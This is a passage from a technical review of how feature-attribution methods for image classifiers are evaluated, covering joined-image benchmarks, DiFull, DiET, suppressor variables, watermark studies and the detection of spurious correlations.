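| Gradient times input | 83.9% | 77.3% | 6.6 | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% | 11.5 | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% | 9.6 | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 30.7% | 25.2 | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 26.5% | 25.2 | 57.3% | 100% |
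| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% | 89.2 | 100% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 4.8% | 82.9 | 100% | 100% |

KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP both estimate Shapley values but err in opposite directions. An experimenter who had only the image classifier would choose KernelSHAP or gradient times input and reject MM-SHAP, while one who had only the text classifier would do the opposite. Gradient times input averages 53% over the two classifiers, barely better than always answering "image".

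One likely reason is the number of pieces. If a method divides the image into 75 pieces and the text into 25, and its scores are mostly noise of about the same size everywhere, the image gets about 75% of the total whatever the classifier does. The halves of a digit-and-garment image have the same number of pixels, so this bias should disappear, although they still differ in brightness.

InterSHAP and CMA, the paper's own method, did much better. CMA treats the whole image as one player and the whole text as another. It searches for changed versions of the input that make the classifier give a different answer, then restores the original image, the original text or both. Let $s_{\text{image}}$, $s_{\text{text}}$ and $s_{\text{both}}$ be the scores of the original answer after each restoration, and $s_{\text{none}}$ its score on the changed version. The image contributes $s_{\text{image}}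 - s_{\text{none}}$ and the text $s_{\text{text}} - s_{\text{none}}$. Whatever remains of the total change is the interaction:

$$(s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{none}}) - (s_{\text{image}} - s_{\text{none}}) - (s_{\text{text}} - s_{\text{none}})$$

This amounts to the earlier check on whether the contributions of two halves add up.

The method applies directly to joined images, with the digit and garment as the two players, but its result can depend heavily on the changed version it finds. One example is the classifier that computes the product $ab$, where $a$ is the digit and $b$ the garment, on an image with $a = b = 1$.

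| Changed version | Digit | Garment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit flipped: $a = -1$, $b = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Garment flipped: $a = 1$, $b = -1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both blank: $a = b = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same classifier and the same image. The last row uses a blank reference, which CMA wouldn't normally accept because it doesn't produce a different answer. The choice of reference doesn't cause this problem for a classifier that computes $a$ alone, because every change that reverses its answer must flip the digit, which then gets all the credit. The choice therefore matters more when the rule is more complex. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions depend on the references. Their search is also slow, taking 45 to 71 seconds per input.

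*GANMEX* applies a similar idea to pixel maps and uses Yang and Kim's images for part of its evaluation. Its baseline is a generated image of the comparison class instead of a black image. For a dress with a 1 above it, the ideal baseline for a comparison with coats would be a coat with the same 1. Integrated gradients would then give every digit pixel a score of zero, because those pixels match the baseline. That would be the correct map for a garment classifier, but it depends on the generator keeping the digit unchanged. If the generator also altered the digit, the digit's pixels could receive nonzero scores.

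### Cells that can't influence each other

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) describes a test called DiFull, which arranges several images in a grid and gives each cell its own classification head, the last part of a network, which turns features into logits. Nothing in the other cells can reach that head, so any score outside its own cell is wrong by construction, and the experimenter doesn't need to randomise anything to establish the ground truth. Without this separation, a map that highlights the wrong part of the picture could be defended on the grounds that the trained network may use that part a little.

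The design is hard on Grad-CAM, which weights each pattern detector by its average gradient over the whole picture. Suppose there are two cells and one detector, which responds with 2 in the top cell and 3 in the bottom one. The top cell's logit is equal to the detector's response there, so the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, and the average is ½. The map is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(2,\ 3) = (1,\ 1.5)$$

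This puts 60% of the score on a cell that can't affect the output. LayerCAM, a related method, multiplies each position by its own gradient and correctly gives $(2, 0)$.

The same thing could happen on a joined image. If a detector for filled areas helps the network recognise a dress and also responds to the thick stroke of a 1, Grad-CAM may highlight the digit even if the answer depends only on the garment. So a Grad-CAM map that highlights the label-free half doesn't show that the network uses that half.

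But the input gradient, gradient times input and occlusion pass DiFull automatically, just as they would on a network that multiplies the digit by zero. A good result for the input gradient in DiFull therefore doesn't contradict its leakage on BlockMNIST, where the network can react to a faint digit in the null block.

Rao also compares the methods at several layers of the network. People usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, so an ordinary comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) covers the same designs and reports that smoothing a finished map considerably improves some methods, including integrated gradients.

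Smoothing can help because neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the scores in the wrong cell alternate between $+3$ and $-3$, while those in the right cell alternate between $+4$ and $-2$. If we keep only the positive scores, the right cell gets 4/7 of the total, or 57%. If we first average neighbouring pixels, the wrong cell has 0 everywhere and the right cell has 1, so the right cell gets 100%. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage over pixel-level methods may therefore come from the averaging done by its coarse grid rather than from identifying more accurately what the classifier uses.

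Averages over many images can also hide occasional bad maps. Both papers sort a method's maps from best to worst and average within each band of the ranking, which shows how the method behaves at its best and worst.

### Small targets and coarse maps

Coarseness is a disadvantage when the important region is small. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, tested this with two datasets. Each Hard MNIST image has a large digit, the known important region, at a random place on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. The other dataset contains chest X-rays, with a small, barely perceptible patch of noise added to every image in the "normal" class.

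Moving the patch to the pneumonia images reduced the X-ray network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, which is convincing evidence that the patch alone determined its answer. For Hard MNIST, the ground truth follows from how the images are built and from the network's accuracy of over 96%.

Each map's score was the intersection over union between its top pixels and the known region, with the number of top pixels set to the number of pixels in the region. The table also gives the approximate percentage of those top pixels that fell inside the region, calculated from the average scores.

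| Method | Hard MNIST, IoU | Top pixels correct | Chest X-ray, IoU | Top pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 21% | 0.017 | 3% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 40% | 0.045 | 9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 46% | 0.000 | 0% |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 56% | 0.528 | 69% |
| DiET | 0.461 | 63% | 0.821 | 90% |

FullGrad combines the input gradient with contributions from the network's inner layers. DiET, the paper's own method, looks for the smallest set of pixels that leaves the output nearly unchanged when a uniform colour replaces all the other pixels. It alternates this search with retraining the network to tolerate the replacement.

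The comparison that puts DiET ahead is uneven, because DiET's maps explain the retrained network and the other maps explain the original one. The two networks made the same prediction on 99.6% of Hard MNIST images and on all the X-rays. But networks can agree on every prediction and still depend on different pixels, as the classifiers $a$ and $2a + b$ do on matched images. Applying all five methods to both networks would be fairer.

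The theory behind DiET shows why redundant halves are a poor test. Bhalla and colleagues also separate signal from distractor, and define the signal as the smallest set of pixels that contains all the information about the label and leaves none in the rest. They prove that, under ideal conditions, their kind of attribution finds the signal if the signal isn't redundant. When the digit and garment both predict the label perfectly, the distractor can't include either of them, so the signal must contain pixels from both. But a search for the smallest sufficient set could stop after finding one. When the halves are independent, the signal lies entirely in the garment, so this problem doesn't arise.

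Grad-CAM's score of zero on the X-rays is striking after its good results on pasted objects. Yang and Kim's objects were a third to a half as large as the scene, whereas the noise patch was tiny. On a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer often has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a patch of 16 by 16 pixels lies within one cell, Grad-CAM highlights exactly that cell, and we break ties at random, a quarter of the top pixels will be correct. Even with the right cell, the intersection over union would therefore be only 0.14.

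Resolution alone can't explain a score of zero, though. Bhalla and colleagues blame a bias towards the centre of the image, which they also saw in other Grad-CAM maps, and say that Grad-CAM can't highlight pixels at the edge. That explanation still seems incomplete, because they placed the patches at random, and a method that always marked the centre should have found a few of them by chance.

Hasić and colleagues ran a similar test with a 3 by 3 marker in the corner of digit images. The overlap with the marker was 0.00 for gradient times input, 0.33 for KernelSHAP, 0.56 for MultiViz and 0.97 for CMA. Gradient times input scores single pixels, but that evidently isn't enough to find a small target.

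The scores also depend on what counts as the target. *NoiseGrad* (2021), which combined MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, considered three regions: the digit's own pixels, the digit plus a 3-pixel margin, and a 16-by-16-pixel box around it. It chose the box because the evidence for a class often extends beyond the object. For example, a map that marked the hole in a 0 would be counted as correct if the target were the box, but not if it were only the digit's pixels. With joined images, the experimenter can use the whole half as the target.

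*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) uses a benchmark of coloured shapes placed on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, and all use the same backgrounds. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. As with independent halves, this shows that the networks used the shapes, but not that they used every pixel of a shape.

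Domeniconi and colleagues scored ten attribution methods by the cosine similarity between each map and the shape, which is 1 for a perfect match. If a network needs only a quarter of a shape's pixels and the map marks exactly those, equally strongly, the similarity is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. A blob that covers the shape and three times as much background also scores 0.5, so the measure can't distinguish a map that may be perfect from a sloppy one.

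They mainly wanted to find out which scores can be trusted on ordinary photographs, where the right answer isn't known. They compared several scores with the cosine similarity on the shapes. Average Drop, which keeps the highlighted parts of an image and measures the loss of confidence, agreed with it least. Their own score, ARCC, agreed most. It combines three requirements: hiding the highest-ranked pixels should hurt the prediction more than hiding the lowest-ranked ones, the map should be compact, and it should stay similar when computed again on the highlighted parts alone. ARCC may have done well partly because it favors compact maps and many of the shapes were small.

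Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the network. The table shows some of the methods. They computed the CAM methods, which are related to Grad-CAM, at an early layer instead of the usual last one.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
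| GradCAM++, refined | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image, had the best ARCC score of the ten original methods on VGG11 and the worst on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. A result from one architecture therefore doesn't necessarily hold for another. These rankings depend on ARCC being a reliable measure.

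The "refined" version stretches the maps from an early layer and all later ones to the same size, then multiplies them. Early layers have fine grids but noisy maps, while late layers have coarse grids but maps that are more specific to the class. A pixel keeps a high score only if it scores high in every map. On a joined image this could remove much of Grad-CAM's spill across the border, because the lowest rows of a digit image are usually blank and an early layer may give them low scores. But multiplication can't restore a region that one of the maps has missed, and on Swin-Tiny refinement made GradCAM++ worse.

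### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The table ranks the methods within each design, with 1 as the best. The two columns for objects on scenes use Yang and Kim's contrast between networks and their test of whether a pasted object gets less attribution than the scenery it covers. A dash means the study didn't include the method or didn't rank it.

| Method | Objects on scenes, two networks | Objects on scenes, one network | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray patch | Digit with text, image classifier | Digit with text, text classifier |
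|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | Top two | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | Lower | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Plain gradient | 4 or lower | Top two | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 4 or lower | Lower | – | – | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 or lower | Lower | – | – | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 or lower | Lower | – | – | – | – |
| FullGrad | – | – | 2 | 2 | – | – |
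| DiET | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | – | – | – | – | 3 | 6 |
| MM-SHAP | – | – | – | – | 7 | 4 |
| EAGLE | – | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| MultiViz | – | – | – | – | 6 | 1 (tie) |
| InterSHAP | – | – | – | – | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) |
| CMA | – | – | – | – | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) |

SmoothGrad beats the plain gradient in three of the four columns that include both. The exception is a test that a map can pass without responding to the label rule. Few results in this literature are more consistent. Grad-CAM beats the plain gradient when the target is large but loses to it when the target is a tiny patch.

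Nobody seems to have run the same set of methods on all these designs, so the table's missing results matter as much as its ranks. Integrated gradients, for example, may rank low on objects and scenes more because of the baseline than the method, since *AttributionLab* found that it failed with one baseline but passed when the baseline was changed to the true background colour.

Grad-CAM would probably do fairly well on the digit-and-garment pair. The digit and the garment each fill half the frame, so its coarse grid would cause only some spill at the border, unless both halves trigger the same detectors. FullGrad is also worth including in the comparison because, among the methods that left the network unchanged, it did best on Hard MNIST and the X-rays.

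## If the label-free half lights up, is the explanation wrong?

The explanation isn't necessarily wrong, because people call a region "important" for at least three reasons. A region is informative if its content helps to predict the label. A classifier depends on a region if its output changes when we replace the region with another ordinary picture of the same kind. A classifier is sensitive to a region if its output changes when we alter the pixels there very slightly. The label-free half is uninformative by design, but a network can still depend on it or be sensitive to it.

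### Three meanings of "important"

A toy version of the running example shows how the three differ. As in the earlier toy problem, $a$ is the digit and $b$ the garment, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. The label equals $b$, and the classifier predicts "dress" if its logit $S$ is positive. In the last row, $\mathrm{clip}(a)$ limits $a$ to the range from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$, so the function is flat around both $a=+1$ and $a=-1$.

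| Halves | $S$ | Is the digit informative? | Change in $S$ if the other digit replaces this one | Size of the gradient on the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | $b$ | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | $3b + a$ | No | 2 | 1 |
| Independent | $b + a^3 - a$ | No | 0 | 2 |
| Independent | $3b + \mathrm{clip}(a)$ | No | 1 | 0 |

All four classifiers get every image right. For $b + a^3 - a$, the gradient is 1 on the garment and 2 on the digit, so a gradient map puts two thirds of its score on the digit, even though swapping one digit for another never changes $S$. A real digit half has 784 pixels, and most ways of changing them don't produce another ordinary digit. A network can easily react to some of these changes, as this contrived-looking formula does, and the feature leakage on BlockMNIST may be an example.

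Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin uses informativeness as its standard. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) define it as the "statistical association property", which requires any feature with a nonzero score to be statistically associated with the label. They argue that people already read maps this way. A radiologist who sees a map highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss the network, and a scientist may take a highlighted gene for a cause of the disease. By this standard, any nonzero score on the label-free half is an error, even if the network uses that half.

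Randomising a half tests for dependence, as do most tests of fidelity. Supporters of this standard disagree about what should replace a hidden feature, most clearly in the case of Shapley values. The interventional version fills in values without regard to the visible features, while the conditional version fills in values that fit them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests a model on inputs that never occur.

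Interventional and conditional Shapley values differ when the two halves are redundant. Suppose a classifier computes $S = a$, so it uses only the digit. The garment's interventional Shapley value is 0. In the conditional version, the garment gets half the credit because seeing it alone reveals the digit. But the interventional calculation has to run the classifier on images of a coat under a 1, which the dataset never contains. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or the data.

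When the halves are independent, there is no need to choose between the two versions. Any digit can appear with any garment, so filling in the digit gives the same result whether or not the garment is taken into account, and both versions give each half as a whole the same score.

A plain gradient measures sensitivity, which people mostly use as a stand-in for dependence. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tested that assumption.

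### An input that helps without being informative

Informativeness and dependence conflict most sharply over suppressors. A suppressor says nothing about the label by itself but helps a model to remove noise from an input that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two inputs, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $n$ is noise:

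$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

We could think of $x_1$ as the brightness of an object in a photograph and $x_2$ as the brightness of the wall behind it, with the lighting affecting both. The best rule is $x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $y$.

Suppose the noise is $-2$, $0$ or $2$ with equal probability. Then $x_1 = 1$, for example, can result from $y = 1$ without noise or from $y = -1$ with a noise of 2, and a model that uses only $x_1$ can be right at most 67% of the time. A model that uses only $x_2$ is right 50% of the time, and one that uses both is right 100% of the time.

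An input with $y = 1$ and $n = 2$ has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradient of the best rule is $(1, -1)$, which puts half of the absolute score on $x_2$. Gradient times input gives $(3, -2)$, which puts 40% on $x_2$. Because the rule is linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero also give $(3, -2)$.

Randomising $x_2$ lowers the accuracy from 100% to 67%, so all these scores would pass a fidelity test. Haufe and colleagues see this as a defect in fidelity tests, because a method can do well on them by highlighting an input that has no association with the label. Their objection applies to the randomising check used throughout this topic, which is a form of what they call permutation feature importance.

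Wilming and colleagues also work out a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best linear rule then satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative input's, so keeping only the highest-scoring feature would keep the suppressor and drop the informative input. Formulas derived for many methods show that the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of Shapley values give the suppressor a nonzero score when $c$ isn't zero.

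The methods that give it exactly zero all use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example with $x_1 - x_2$, the output is $y$, so the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ "uses" $x_2$ at all. If the lighting in the room changes, both inputs change and the output stays the same. But editing only $x_2$ in the file, as randomising does, changes the output. Both descriptions are correct, so the choice between them depends on the explanation's purpose.

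An auditor who sees a map highlight an applicant's sex in a hiring model may conclude that the model discriminates, although the model may use that input only to remove differences unrelated to performance. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the input is informative. A developer needs to know whether the model depends on it, because deleting $x_2$ as uninformative loses a third of the model's accuracy. Dependence also seems the better standard for judging whether an attribution method describes a network correctly, since a method that hid $x_2$ would omit something the network does.

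Nobody knows how often this matters outside constructed examples. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods highlight suppressors in simulated data, but says the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Why joining rules out suppressors

Joined images with independent halves avoid most of this dispute. Let $a$ now stand for the whole digit picture, $b$ for the whole garment picture and $y$ for the label. If the experimenter draws the digit independently of the garment and the label together, Bayes' rule gives

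$$p(y \mid a, b) = \frac{p(a \mid y, b)\,p(y \mid b)}{p(a \mid b)} = \frac{p(a)\,p(y \mid b)}{p(a)} = p(y \mid b)$$

Given the garment, the digit can't improve a classifier's prediction. It can't help remove noise either, because the digit and the garment have no noise in common. The ideal (Bayes-optimal) classifier therefore doesn't use the digit, and nobody can defend a map that highlights the digit by calling the digit a suppressor. The same argument works when the label follows the digit and when a coin flip decides which picture goes on top.

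The word "together" matters when the label is the product of digit and garment, as in an earlier example. The digit is then independent of the garment and also independent of the label, but the classifier still needs it. If the association property is applied to one half at a time, neither half should get any score, and the correct map would be blank. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that interactions need further work.

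A real network can still depend on the digit unnecessarily, as $3b + a$ does, because training does little to remove the $a$ once accuracy is perfect. Comparing the logits before and after swapping digits would reveal this dependence.

Suppression can also return if the two pictures overlap. Suppose we overlay a semi-transparent digit on the garment instead of placing the digit above it. A pixel inside the garment then contains garment plus digit, while a pixel just outside contains only digit. The network can subtract the second pixel from the first to remove the digit's contribution, which is the rule $x_1 - x_2$ again.

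Preprocessing can cause a subtler overlap. If a program subtracts each joined image's mean brightness, a thick digit makes every garment pixel darker, so the digit half contains information about how much brightness to add back to the garment. Subtracting the same number from every image avoids this.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A map can also highlight a region for reasons that have little to do with the network, such as the region's brightness or sharp edges. *Feature salience*, the February 2026 watermark study, tests how much such features affect the maps.

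The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. The watermark was a translucent logo with text. In the class-linked training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the last set none did. For each set, the researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks, one for each combination of five random data splits and five sets of starting weights.

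The table shows how well the networks told dogs from cats, measured by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training images | Class-linked test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

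The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets.

The researchers then computed maps with five methods: deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so 1 means that the watermark gets no more than an ordinary part of the picture. These are the averages for cats:

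| Training images | Watermark in test image | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | Yes | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | Yes | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermarks | Yes | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Class-linked | No | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so a value of 1.89 means it gets about 23% of the total score. An edge filter, which uses no network, gives 1.79 on the same watermarked cats.

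The results don't fit the idea that the maps mainly showed what is informative, because the class-linked networks did not have the highest values by a wide margin. They also don't fit the idea that the maps mainly showed suppressors, because the balanced networks were not well above those trained without watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the training watermarks were class-linked or balanced explained 2% to 3%.

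*Feature salience* concludes that a feature's attribution score depends much more on its visual prominence than on what the network has learned. It therefore recommends re-examining earlier successes of attribution methods. In 2019, for example, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The new results suggest that the method might have highlighted the watermark even if the network hadn't used it.

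Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers stored dark pixels as large numbers and bright ones as small numbers, then retrained the networks, which performed about as well as before. For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients behaved similarly except for networks trained without watermarks, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still scored the watermark highly. An edge filter gives the same result under both encodings, so most of the methods must have been responding to the size of the stored numbers, which is the brightness problem from the discussion of scoring, here in trained networks.

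The second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced test images, so the networks had relied heavily on lightness. But four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, however the researchers had trained the network. Only deconvolution behaved as we would want. It responded to the altered lightness only in the networks that had learned to use it, and in those it responded to darkening and brightening alike.

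The results are strong evidence against trusting these maps by eye, but the conclusion about what networks have learned goes too far in some respects. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the class-linked ones, where most watermarks are on dogs. The unfamiliar watermark evidently changed their outputs, probably by making dogs look more like cats. A map that highlights the watermark is wrong if it should show only informative features, but at least partly right if it should show what the output depends on. Every test photograph exists with and without the watermark, so comparing the change in each network's logit with the change in its map would test fidelity directly.

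The figure of 2% to 3% also makes the effect of training look smaller than it is, because it is a share of all the variation, including the large part that comes from adding the watermark to the test image. For integrated gradients, in the comparison of class-linked and balanced networks, the watermark's presence accounts for 70% of the variation and the training set for 2%, which is about 7% of the remaining 30%. For LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a cat image raises the value by 1.10 in class-linked networks, 39% more than the 0.79 in balanced ones. So the maps did contain some information about the shortcut, though a person could hardly have seen it in a single map.

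Taking absolute values probably removed more of this information. Suppose a watermark scores $+3$ towards "dog" in every image for one network. For a second network, it scores $+3$ in half of the images and $-3$ in the other half. The average absolute score is 3 for both networks, but the average signed score is 3 for the first and 0 for the second.

The researchers also used each method's default settings, including a black baseline where one is needed, and tested only one network design, with three convolutional layers. Using the defaults is fair, since ordinary users can't tune a method either. However, they left out the plain gradient, occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is the most serious omission because it did so well in Yang and Kim's comparison of two networks.

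The watermark was also only a secondary cue. The class-linked networks still reached 0.86 without any watermarks, so even they must have relied largely on the animals. Changing the label rule on joined images can move a network's dependence almost completely from one half to the other, which gives an attribution method a much larger difference to detect. A method can still miss that difference, as gradient times input did on digits paired with text.

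### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark and colleagues had looked for the effect of suppressors in an earlier experiment, with the T-shaped and L-shaped blocks mentioned in the discussion of controls. They placed the blocks on backgrounds of independent pixel noise, smoothed noise, or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share their noise, so a pixel beside the shape contains some of the same noise as the pixels in the shape, which makes it a suppressor. One of the four tasks was linear. In the other three, the shape multiplied the background, the shape was moved and rotated, or both shapes appeared and their combination determined the class.

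Most methods gave worse maps on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and the drop was clearest for moving shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. But they also adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the networks would reach at least 80% accuracy, which usually made the shapes fainter on the smoothed backgrounds. The weight of the moving shapes fell from 0.575 to 0.375, and that of the multiplied shapes from 0.64 to 0.04. A method that favours prominent things would also do worse on fainter shapes, so it is hard to tell whether suppressors or faintness caused the drop. Only the combination task had the same weight, 0.1, on both backgrounds.

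In the combination task, each of the two shapes is either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match, which is the product rule again. No single pixel is associated with the class, but Clark and colleagues count both shapes as important by extending the definition to features linked to the class by construction. Counting both shapes seems right.

Methods designed to ignore suppressors didn't solve the problem either. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the covariance idea to neural networks, did well on the linear task but worse when the shapes moved. They were best on the combination task, probably because they tend to draw both shapes the network has learned, and both are present in that task. The maps also differed greatly between a fully connected and a convolutional network that solved the same task, so two apparently interchangeable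 networks could give a user very different explanations.

### Garments and networks that never learned garments

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* has some evidence that maps can follow a network to a dull part of the picture, which they would never do if prominence explained everything. The paper put all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The paper then compared the maps with an ideal one that marks only the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while random maps scored almost zero. The dog images prove little because bamboo is full of edges, but a plain sky is less prominent than a bird, so the bird images are better evidence.

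The Fashion-MNIST comparison mentioned earlier measured how closely the maps of networks trained on other data matched those of a network trained on garments. The table shows the maps' visual similarity and the rank correlation of their pixels. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Similarity, digit network | Rank correlation, digit network | Similarity, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
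|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LRP-ε | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

For the first three methods, the maps look fairly similar even though their pixel rankings are unrelated. Some of the similarity probably comes from the empty background, which stays dark in many maps. A person who saw a coat clearly outlined in such a map might conclude that the network recognises coats, although it was trained only on digits.

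When a digit network receives only a picture of a coat, its logits for the ten digits still depend on the coat, so a map that outlines the coat is reasonable by the standard of dependence. A joined image, however, also contains a digit. If swapping the garments left the network's logits unchanged and the map still outlined the coat, the map would be wrong by the standards of both informativeness and dependence.

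## Does passing the test mean a method will expose real shortcuts?

Passing a joined-image test doesn't mean that a method will expose a real shortcut, because the test is unusually easy. It has only two candidate regions, which don't overlap, and each fills half of a small picture. Both are plainly visible, and the experimenter knows about them in advance. An X-ray classifier might depend on a small tag near the edge, on how sharp the background is, or on a tint that one scanner gives to every image. The person checking the classifier may not have thought of any of these.

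### When the user doesn't know the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider an engineer who receives a trained network for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it depends on a hospital tag in the radiographs. To test whether explanations would help her find this out, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, grade arthritis from knee radiographs, and tell ten dog breeds apart. For each defective network, they added a cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

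They then checked that the networks used the cues. They added the cue to images that had no cue and that the network didn't assign to the linked class, and counted how often the answer changed to that class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% for every cue and class. Like randomised accuracy, this counts only changed answers, so adding a cue may still change a normal network's logits a little.

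Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They defined these measures:

- K-SSD compares the defective network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the maps of a defective and a normal network on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because a user who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
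- The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two networks' maps on images with the cue. A high value is again bad.
- FAM-GT compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the cue. A high value means that the map points to a cue the network doesn't rely on.

The table shows K-SSD followed by FAM-GT for the tag.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
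| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, three of the four methods scored almost as well for a network that ignored the tag as for one that relied on it, and the fourth, the plain gradient, scored higher for the network that ignored it. Comparing two classifiers on the same images is meant to catch this problem. We would miss it if we read only the first number in each pair, by which guided backpropagation looks best.

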